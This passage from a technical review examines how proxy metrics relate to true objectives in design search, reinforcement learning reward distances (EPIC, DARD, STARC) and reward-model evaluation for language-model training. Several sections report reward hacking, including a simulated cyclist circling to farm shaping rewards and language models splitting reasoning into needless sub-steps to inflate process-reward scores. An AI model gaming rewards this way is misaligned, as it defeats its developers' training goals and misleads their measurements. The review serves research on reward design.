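2. The proxy's error is therefore u. For designs spread evenly over the square, a safety margin of 0.9 covers the error 90% of the time. The corrected rule is v ≤ 0.1.
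3. A search that wants v as large as possible returns v = 0.1. If it also prefers a small u, it returns u = 0, which is safe. If it prefers a large u, it returns u = 1, which is unsafe because the sum is 1.1.

The margin covers 90% of random designs, yet anywhere from none to all of the designs the search returns may be unsafe, depending on the search's objective. In the researchers' experiments, margins that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the returned decisions. Reweighting the random sample can't correct this when the returned designs lie exactly on the boundary, where a random design almost never falls. The researchers instead set the margin by checking a sample of returned designs with the simulator. On new problems, every margin their method certified kept violations below the target rate.

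A sufficiently accurate proxy can select designs that meet the constraints even when its ranking is uncertain. *CHORD* (2026) describes a search for designs of stellarators, fusion devices that confine hot gas with twisted magnetic fields. The original surrogate and three replacements each selected 50 designs, and 199 of the 200 met all the constraints. The other missed a limit of 0.725 by less than 0.001. Yet each replacement shared only 12 to 17 of its top 50 designs with the original surrogate.

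When candidates must meet a threshold, the MAE should cover those near it, and errors that make a candidate look safer than it is should be counted separately. The most direct measure is the share of accepted candidates that fail the true test, and rank correlation cannot replace it.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation alternates between fitting a surrogate to all measurements so far and choosing the next candidate to measure. The surrogate predicts a value ŷ for each candidate and an uncertainty σ̂. A common rule, the upper confidence bound, picks the candidate with the highest

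ŷ + βσ̂

where β sets how much the search favours uncertain candidates. With β = 0.3, a candidate with a predicted value of 4.8 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 5.4, and beats one with a predicted value of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 5.3. If the surrogate gave the first candidate an uncertainty of only 1, the choice would reverse, although the order of the predicted values is the same.

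*Ranking Models for Bayesian Optimization*, an article on molecular discovery, reports good results from surrogates trained only to rank pairs of molecules, even though Bayesian optimisation seems to require accurate values and well-calibrated uncertainties. In simulated searches, the algorithm started with 10 random molecules and chose 100 more, one at a time. The researchers measured how quickly it found the 100 best in each dataset.

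Neural networks trained to rank molecules often found good ones sooner than the same networks trained to predict values. The advantage was clearest where small changes in a molecule's structure caused large jumps in its properties. On smoother problems, a Gaussian process trained to predict values also did well.

Kendall's coefficient on held-out molecules was also more closely related to search performance than R-squared was. For one type of ranking network, the correlation between Kendall's coefficient and search performance was 0.64 on one group of datasets and 0.52 on another. R-squared had no reliable relationship with search performance, and better-calibrated models did not necessarily lead to better searches.

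Tan and colleagues also tried a ranking loss in Bayesian optimisation. Replacing squared error with ListNet raised the final score by 33% on Superconductor and 14% on TF-Bind-8. It made no difference on Ant or D'Kitty, and the 4% gain on TF-Bind-10 was smaller than the variation between runs.

These results do not show that order alone is enough, because the networks that estimated uncertainty still used the gaps between their scores. However, β = 0.3 gave that uncertainty little weight. A candidate could overtake one with a higher predicted value only if its uncertainty was larger by more than three times the gap between their predicted values. Calibration would matter more with a larger β.

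For this kind of search, rank correlation should be the main metric, alongside a calibration check. For surrogates trained to rank, the researchers checked whether pairs that the model ordered with, say, 80% confidence were in the right order about 80% of the time. They still recommend predicting actual values when the search has safety limits or other constraints. Users then also need to know the error near each limit.

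## How should a proxy be compared with the truth when it scores single steps?

Many proxies score one step of a task at a time, such as a robot's movement or a line of a mathematical argument. The search, however, chooses between policies, and each policy leads to a whole sequence of steps. A policy's value is its average **return**, the sum of the step rewards with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

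The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward that arrives one step later counts half as much.

Suppose a robot starts in state S and has to reach a goal G, either directly or through a middle state M. The table gives the true rewards and the scores of two proxies, with γ = 0.5.

| | True reward | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from S to G | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Step from S to M | 0 | 3 | 0 |
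| Step from M to G | 6 | −4 | 5 |
| Return of the direct route | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Return of the route through M | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

Over the three steps, proxy P has an MAE of 5 and a linear correlation of −0.99 with the true reward. Proxy Q has an MAE of 0.67 and a linear correlation of 0.95, and it puts the steps in the right order. Yet P ranks the two routes correctly and Q ranks them wrongly.

### Potential shaping

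Proxy P is the true reward with an addition called potential shaping. Each state gets a number Φ, its potential, and each step from s to s′ gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here the potentials of S, M and G are 2, 10 and 0, so the step from S to M gains 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. The additions cancel along a route:

1. A route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on gains [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …
2. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains.
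3. The first part is zero if the route ends in a state with zero potential, and it shrinks to nothing if the route goes on forever.
4. Every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). In the example, both returns fall by 2.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. They also proved that rescaling is the only other change to the rewards guaranteed to keep the same policies best when nothing more is known about the environment.

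Designers use shaping to speed up learning by rewarding progress, but bonuses that aren't potential-based can backfire. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect them indefinitely. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the learner with different estimates of each state's value.

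### Comparing whole routes

One way to avoid the problem is to compare returns instead of step scores. But shaping changes each return by the potential of its starting state, so if the starts vary, shaping can make two unrelated rewards look almost identical. The remedy is to compare only routes with the same start. Differences between prompts distort a language model judge's correlation in a similar way, and the same remedy applies.

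*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Kendall's coefficient that allows for ties. A person compares pairs of routes, and the coefficient measures how well the returns agree with those preferences, so nobody needs to know the true reward. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient led them to choose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often.

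The coefficient needs many comparisons, however. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to screen rewards for a racing game and found it reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The main experiments collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that compares step rewards directly, after removing any shaping. The calculation has three steps:

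1. Convert each reward R to a canonical form, which is the same for all its shaped versions:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, E is an average, S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently.
2. Calculate the linear correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution.
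3. Convert ρ to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

To see why the first step works, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds the following to the four terms:

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

These add up to zero.

In the robot example, suppose that all nine moves, including staying in the same state, are equally likely. Suppose also that P's shaping applies to every move, and that the true reward and proxy Q are 0 for every move not already described. The step from S to M then has a canonical score of −0.11 under both the true reward and P, although its original scores were 0 under the true reward and 3 under P. The EPIC distance from the true reward is 0 for P and 0.13 for Q.

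Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on the regret from using the proxy's best policy instead of the true best one:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards. Like the density ratio in an earlier section, K limits how much more likely any step can be under either policy than in the coverage distribution. The bound shows that regret vanishes as the distance approaches 0, but it can be very loose. For proxy Q, the bound exceeds 70, although regret in the example cannot exceed 1.

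To test the distance, they learned rewards for a simulated maze in several ways, trained policies on each reward, and measured the policies' true return. They also trained policies in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the truth | True return, first maze | True return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
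| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Small distances were associated with good returns in both mazes. But the researchers built a reward function called Mirage that is correct except near a false goal, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. Its distance was only 0.02 when the steps came from a random policy and almost 0 when they came from an expert, because neither often visited the false goal. A mixture of the two policies raised the distance to 0.40. Training on Mirage gave a return of −30.4.

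### DARD: using only realistic steps

EPIC draws the two states of a step independently, so its averages include steps that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Such steps are absent from a learned reward's training data, so its scores for them may be meaningless. To avoid this, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that uses a model of the environment to draw next states that are possible or nearly so. DARD is otherwise similar to EPIC and also removes shaping.

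In a simulated robot arm task, policies trained on a reward learned from labels had an average return of 82, while those trained on a reward learned from preferences had an average return of 33. On steps from a random policy, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the preference reward (0.165) than for the label reward (0.182), which is the wrong order. The DARD distances were in the right order, at 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the label reward.

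Noise in the learned reward can dominate a DARD comparison when neighbouring steps all earn nearly the same reward, as they do when a robot moves in tiny increments. Wulfe and colleagues also do not prove a bound on regret.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC's bound because ‖R‖ can be very large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. Losing most of the available reward could then look negligible relative to ‖R‖. The paper also shows that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies identically in every environment. DARD has a related problem, since rewards for impossible steps can still affect it.

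They propose a family of distances, also called STARC. One version works as follows:

1. Replace the reward for taking action a in state s with the average of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s), where V is a state's average return under some fixed policy. This removes shaping. It also averages over the action's possible outcomes, because only their average affects a policy's value.
2. Divide the results by their overall size, which removes differences in scale.
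3. Measure the distance between the two sets of numbers.

Suppose the fixed policy picks each of the robot's routes half the time. Under the true reward, V(S) is 2.5, so the direct route scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the route through M scores +0.5. Proxy P gives the same two scores. Q gives +0.25 and −0.25, which after rescaling are the exact opposite of the true scores, so its STARC distance is the largest possible. Its DARD distance is also the largest possible. EPIC gives Q a much smaller distance, 0.13, because EPIC is meant to apply whatever moves the environment allows, and so doesn't take into account that the robot can only choose between two routes here.

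A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. Otherwise, if the proxy rates one policy at least as high as another, choosing it can lose at most

U × (highest true return − lowest true return) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound, with a smaller constant, guarantees that some pair of policies really does lose that much. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

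| Distance | What it needs besides the rewards | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Distributions of states, actions and steps | Upper bound on the regret of the best policies, relative to the size of the rewards |
| DARD | The same, plus a model of the environment | No regret bound proved |
| STARC | Usually samples from the environment and estimates of V | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, relative to the range of returns |

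Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with only 32 states, where exact calculation is easy. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the STARC version above. In a continuous robot task, their sampling method estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90 instead of 0, but it still ranked five rewards in the expected order.

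Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that estimating V can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. EPIC and DARD need less computation but become unreliable when the data contain few of the possible steps. For example, on a 10-by-10 grid, EPIC's averages cover at least 10,000 combinations of states, while a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Their distance, SRRD, adds averages to the canonical form to handle these gaps.

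### What these distances leave out

EPIC's regret bound covers only the best policy for each reward. Training may stop far short of that policy, and two rewards at distance 0 can differ greatly in how quickly a policy learns from them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy's usefulness also depends on the starting policy and the training method, neither of which affects these distances.

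The reward that serves as the truth may also poorly reflect what the designer intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found examples while comparing methods that use language models to write reward functions for simulated robots. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the available reward, but human raters judged the movements of all 9 unnatural.

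### Scoring the steps of an argument

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning. No published work seems to have tested EPIC, DARD or STARC on such models, but several studies report the same difficulty in combining step scores.

Suppose a solution has nine steps that are each 99% likely to be right and one that is 10% likely. The average is 90%, but the whole solution has only a 9% chance of being right if each figure assumes that the earlier steps are right. Adding nine more easy steps would raise the average to 94% without improving the solution. In *ScalePRM* (2025), language models learned to inflate the average this way. When average step correctness made up 40% of the reward, they split simple operations into needless sub-steps, and that reward scheme performed worst of the four tested.

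One solution is to score each step as log(1 − h), where h is the chance that the reasoning first goes wrong there. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, these scores add up to the log probability that the final answer is correct.

Another option is potential shaping, which can use the quality of the reasoning so far as the potential. In the version used by *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the step terms cancel and leave the score of the finished response. That score can still affect which response gets the highest reward, unless all finished responses have the same potential. *Length Value Model* (2026) avoids this by setting the final potential to zero, and notes that the usual guarantee no longer directly applies if the potential changes during training.

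Testing only the final choice can hide poor step scores. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that language models often reach correct answers through flawed steps, so a process reward model that doesn't penalise those flaws can look better in best-of-n than it should. Using the last step's score worked best for models trained on estimated chances of success, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked best for those trained on judgements of each step. The paper recommends testing individual steps as well as best-of-n.

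### Accurate predictions and poor control

A related problem arises when the proxy predicts the next state instead of scoring it. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Developers usually train the model to predict the next state accurately, but they want good control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that better one-step predictions did not always go with better control. A model's overall accuracy can be higher or lower than its accuracy in the few situations that matter for a task. Lambert and colleagues proposed giving some training examples more weight than others.

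Small errors can also build up when a plan feeds each prediction into the next. An overestimate of 2% per step compounds to 22% after 10 steps and 169% after 50. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable when a system has a single task, but becomes critical when its environment changes.

### Choosing between policies using old data

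Trying out a policy is sometimes too risky or expensive, for example in medicine. Offline policy evaluation estimates each policy's return from records of past decisions made under other policies. The policies are the candidates, and the estimated returns are their proxy scores.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used absolute error, Spearman's rank correlation and **regret@k**. Regret@k is the true return of the best policy minus that of the best one among the k with the highest estimates, so it measures how much return a user loses by trying only those k. Suppose four policies have true returns of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the estimates are 70, 60, 80 and 75. The mean absolute error is 46.25 and Spearman's coefficient is 0.6. Regret@1 is 10, because the third policy has the highest estimate, but regret@2 is 0, because the best policy has the second-highest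 estimate.

The DOPE benchmark (Fu et al., 2021) adopted the same three metrics. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that rank correlation and regret@k help in choosing a policy, while absolute error helps in judging whether the chosen policy is good enough to deploy. In the example, the estimates are a fair guide to which policies to try, but they are far too high to show whether any policy is safe to use.

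## Which reward model metrics predict how good the trained language model will be?

Training a language model on a reward model's scores takes far more compute than testing the reward model on labelled responses. Developers therefore choose between reward models using offline metrics, most often pairwise accuracy. Several research groups have tested this practice by using many reward models and comparing the results with the models' metric scores. Accuracy predicts best-of-n results well when the reward models differ widely in quality. It predicts reinforcement learning results much less reliably, and no study has yet established a better metric.

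### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In 2024, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compared ten reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The researchers made them differ by flipping a different share of the preference labels in each one's training data. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true objective and the other nine as proxies, and measured

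result = (true reward with the proxy − starting true reward) / (true reward with the true objective − starting true reward)

A result of 1 means optimising for the proxy worked as well as optimising for the true objective, and a negative result means optimising for the proxy did harm.

The researchers measured reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of labelled pairs. This accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n with 1,280 responses, and 0.61 with the results of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, which they ran without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

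The researchers also compared other metrics, using five responses per prompt. They calculated each correlation within a prompt and averaged it over prompts, which avoids any distortion from differences between prompts.

| Metric | Spearman correlation with best-of-n result | Spearman correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.68 |
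| Kendall's rank correlation | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pairwise accuracy, all pairs | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Share of the possible gain when choosing from five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The first five metrics predicted the results about equally well. Calibration error, which measures the mismatch between score gaps and preference probabilities, barely predicted them. But this was a poor test of calibration, because best-of-n ignores the size of the scores and the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

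Taking test responses from the language model being optimised did not reliably help, and the quality of the responses had a larger effect. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted results for best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of a good and a middling response best predicted results for PPO. The researchers suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to judge better responses.

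Testing the reward model on the same category of prompts as the language model helped mainly for best-of-n. Best-of-n results on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only at 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other categories. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics hardly predicted results on mathematics (a correlation of 0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also affects the others. As the researchers paraphrased more of the test prompts, accuracy became steadily less informative about PPO results, and the effect was smaller for best-of-n.

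A moderate KL penalty made PPO results easier to predict from reward model accuracy. In a separate set of runs, the correlation between the two rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. But the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy.

The study also shows why accuracy cannot predict over-optimisation. If each proxy score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, the arcsine formula from an earlier section converts a pairwise accuracy A into a linear correlation, r = sin(π(A − 1/2)), and r² is the share of the proxy gain that is real. An accuracy of 75% gives a correlation of 0.71, so half of the proxy gain is real. Some of the reward models departed from this pattern. With one of them as the true objective, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-n chose from more samples, but with another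 it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some with similar accuracy.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the trained language models. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
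2. The reward model scored them. Its favourite became the preferred response, and one at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected response.
3. Training with DPO (direct preference optimisation) made the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

The researchers then put the nine models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between them and three untrained models. The nine models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, with margins of error of about 10 points, while the original model scored 1178. Five of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, although all nine had done well on the benchmark. Among the nine, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower ratings.

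Frick and colleagues tested the reward models against 16,038 earlier human votes on responses from 20 language models. Pairwise accuracy on these votes best predicted the final ratings, with a linear correlation of about 0.77. The Spearman and Kendall coefficients had almost no predictive value.

That finding is not evidence against using rank correlation to compare rankings of answers to the same prompt, because Frick and colleagues used the coefficients to compare rankings of language models. They ranked the 20 language models using each reward model, then compared this ranking with the one based on human votes. Each language model's place depended on about 1,600 comparisons, which means many individual mistakes could cancel out.

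For example, suppose people prefer model X's answer to model Y's 60% of the time. A reward model that recognises X's style and always picks X's answer ranks the two models correctly, but agrees with only 60% of the votes. It may be unable to tell X's good answers from X's bad ones, as it must when all 16 responces come from the same model. The reward model that produced the highest-rated language model had a Spearman coefficient of 0.93 on the ranking of models, but agreed with only 67% of individual votes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* instead computed the coefficients on answers to the same prompt, and found that they predicted results as well as accuracy did.

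Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the final rating better than its average did. They divided the votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and put the scores in each category on the same scale. The correlation between accuracy and the final rating peaked at 0.80 when they used scores near the bottom of each reward model's range across categories. They suggest this is because a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they compared many ways of combining the categories on only nine reward models.

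### Best-of-n is easier to predict than training

Newer evidence confirms that accuracy predicts best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on choosing among 16 responses and found a linear correlation of 0.87 between the models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and their average results. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions predicted the results best, and scores on its mathematics questions were especially useful for predicting results on mathematics and coding tasks.

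The pattern was different when they used 17 of the reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it led to similar results. The best of the trained models slightly outperformed a version of Tulu trained on the same preference data with DPO. The DPO version averaged 60.3 on nine tasks, compared with 54.1 before training.

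PPO results were much worse when the reward model and the policy did not share a lineage. Some reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different later training. Those with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n performance well and PPO performance poorly.

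The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model. The experiment doesn't show why lineage matters. It also compared the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs, so a reward model that made performance decline late in training could still look good.

### The right label for the wrong reason

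Some reward models write an explanation before choosing between two responses. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of these explanations predicts the results of training. They first compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. Training with Qwen3-14B raised the language model's average test score, but training with RRM-32B lowered it sharply. The average rose with Qwen3-14B because large gains in conversation outweighed small losses in mathematics, science and coding.

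A reward model can choose the right label for the wrong reason. For example, when a user is upset, it may correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply but give the reply's clearer bulleted list as the reason. A language model trained on such judgements could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of the correct labels from the reward model RRM-32B had explanations that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for the reward model Qwen3-14B.

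The researchers combined both requirements in a **fidelity score**, the share of all pairs for which the reward model gives the right label and a matching reason:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct labels with a wrong reason)

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 74.7% × 0.41, or 31%. For Qwen3-14B it is 74.1% × 0.60, or 44%.

Across the reward models used in training, the linear correlation with the final result was 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity.

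That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity, so fidelity is still ahead, but by much less. These six were also closely related, as two were Qwen3 models and the other four were versions of them that the researchers had trained.

Lai and colleagues tested the effect of fidelity more directly by training two versions of each Qwen3 reward model. They rewarded one version for correct labels alone and the other only when the reason matched as well. Language models trained with the second version scored higher on average, at 59.7 against 57.6 with the smaller reward model and 61.7 against 59.4 with the larger.

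Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. It also had the lowest rate of wrong reasons when tested, which may partly reflect agreement with its own style of reasoning. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid explanations. The metric also can't be used on ordinary reward models, because they output only a number.

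### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Pairwise accuracy counts every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues show that under policy gradient, some errors slow training or ruin the result, while others make no difference or even help. Their analysis considers one prompt, exact gradients and very small training steps. In the simple policy from an earlier section, with one parameter per response, each parameter grows at the rate

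probability of the response × (its proxy score − average proxy score)

**Benign errors** have little effect on training, and the formula suggests two kinds. If a response scores below the policy's starting average, training makes the policy less likely to produce it. The average never falls during this idealised training, so the response's score stays below it. Scoring a terrible response −0.5 instead of −1 therefore does little harm if the average starts at 0. Scoring the best response below the average is harmful, however, because the policy needs to learn that response.

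Errors on very rare responses are also benign, because the rate of change includes the response's probability. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and on the true reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T if the wrongly scored responses are rare enough. Their total starting probability must be at most

2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Here ε is the largest allowed difference in the probability of any set of responses, Δ is the largest scoring error, and B limits the size of the numerical features that describe each response. If B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about one in a million at T = 1 and four in a hundred billion at T = 2. The guarantee therefore covers only a limited amount of training, and a rare response with the highest proxy score can still come to dominate the model's output later.

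**Beneficial errors** make the true reward increase faster. Suppose a policy chooses among one excellent response, one mediocre response and 80 bad ones. The table shows how fast each parameter grows at the start of training with the true rewards and with a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Growth with true rewards | Growth with the proxy |
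|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 19% | 0.8 | 0.273 | −0.004 |
| Each bad response | 1% | −1 | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response's parameter grows 17 times as fast as the excellent one's, because the policy already generates the mediocre response far more often. The excellent response becomes less likely at first. With the proxy, only the excellent response's parameter grows.

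Shang and colleagues prove that this detour can be arbitrarily long. Let p be the starting probability of the best response, and suppose a mediocre response is much more likely.

1. With the true rewards, the policy first concentrates almost entirely on the mediocre response.
2. The gradient then nearly vanishes, because a policy that almost always writes the same response has little to compare it with. Escaping takes a time of at least the order of p^(−14/13).
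3. If the proxy gives the mediocre response the lowest score, the policy moves directly towards the best one. This takes a time of at most the order of 1/p.

The difference between these times grows without limit as p approaches 0, but the ratio between the two bounds grows slowly. Making p a million times smaller increases the ratio only about threefold.

The same error, scoring a mediocre response too low, can also do harm. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the best one. The researchers prove that in some such cases, the low score keeps the policy from ever reaching the best response, while training on the true rewards succeeds.

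**Harmful errors** include reward hacking, in which a bad response scores higher than the best one. Even if it scores lower, a bad response can delay training by drawing the policy towards it, as a mediocre response can.

| Error in the proxy | Likely effect on training | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | The policy may learn the bad response | Harmful |
| A common bad response scores above average but below the best one | The policy may stall on the bad response | Harmful |
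| A response other than the best has a wrong score that is below the starting average | Little | Benign |
| A very rare response has a wrong score | Little, unless training lasts long enough | Benign |
| A common mediocre response has a low score | The policy may find the best response sooner | Beneficial |

Shang and colleagues illustrated the problem with mediocre responses by training Qwen3-1.7B to write responses that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with the half points, but it learned both with the stricter reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Initial difficulty is not the only factor, because in some other cases the half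 points worked and the stricter reward failed.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this theory to adjust pairwise accuracy. Each test example has a prompt, a preferred response and one or more rejected responses. Ordinary accuracy counts a success if the preferred response has the highest score. **Harm-aware accuracy** counts a success if

highest score of a rejected response < max(score of the preferred response, average score of the policy's own responses)

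Suppose the reward model gives the policy's own responses to a prompt an average score of 5. If it scores the preferred response 2 and the rejected one 3, it has misordered them, so ordinary accuracy counts a failure. Harm-aware accuracy still counts a success, because training would make the rejected response less likely anyway. If the scores are 5.5 and 6, harm-aware accuracy also counts a failure, because training could make the rejected response more likely.

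Harm-aware accuracy can never be lower than ordinary accuracy, and it sometimes does not count a serious mistake as an error. For example, if the preferred response in the first case were the best possible one, its score of 2 would train the policy to avoid it. The metric also needs new responses and scores for each language model, although this takes little compute compared with training.

To test the metric, the researchers used RLOO to train four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model with each of 13 reward models, and ran each combination three times. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true rewards. For each metric, they calculated the Spearman correlation with the average gain in true reward. They also calculated the percentage of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the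 reward model with the highest score on that metric.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the gain than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the gain. But all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to examples whose responses the policy was likely to write did not help consistently, even though errors on rare responses should be benign.

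The results were similar with different prompts, with another reward model as the ground truth, and with a GPT model judging the trained models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Shang and colleagues conclude that reliably predicting the results of training may require more than adjustments to accuracy, noting that rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward.

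### How much these correlations can show

Most of these studies compared too few reward models to measure a correlation precisely. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated using Fisher's transformation and treating the reward models as independent.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation of accuracy with the result | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
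| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, on HelpSteer3 | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Below 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.8 for a value of 0.4 |

Only the best-of-16 result is precise. The other intervals overlap so much that the studies do not clearly disagree. With nine reward models, a correlation of zero has an interval of about −0.66 to 0.66, so Frick and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate relationship for the Spearman and Kendall coefficients.

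*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* is not in the table because its 90 comparisons reuse the same ten reward models and so are far from independent.

The choice of summary statistic can hide this uncertainty. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested how well reward models identify responses that suit a particular user. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and compared this with how the models ranked when used for best-of-16 and PPO. The Spearman correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, while NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking, was 0.92 and 0.93. Two older benchmarks had an NDCG of 0.66 to 0.70 with Spearman correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14, so a fairly high NDCG can occur with almost no overall agreement between the rankings.

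Ma and colleagues calculated their correlation from only six reward models. With six, a Spearman coefficient has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance. They describe their rankings as statistically robust because they measured each model's accuracy on about 1,000 pairs in each category, which makes the individual accuracies precise but doesn't make up for the small number of models.

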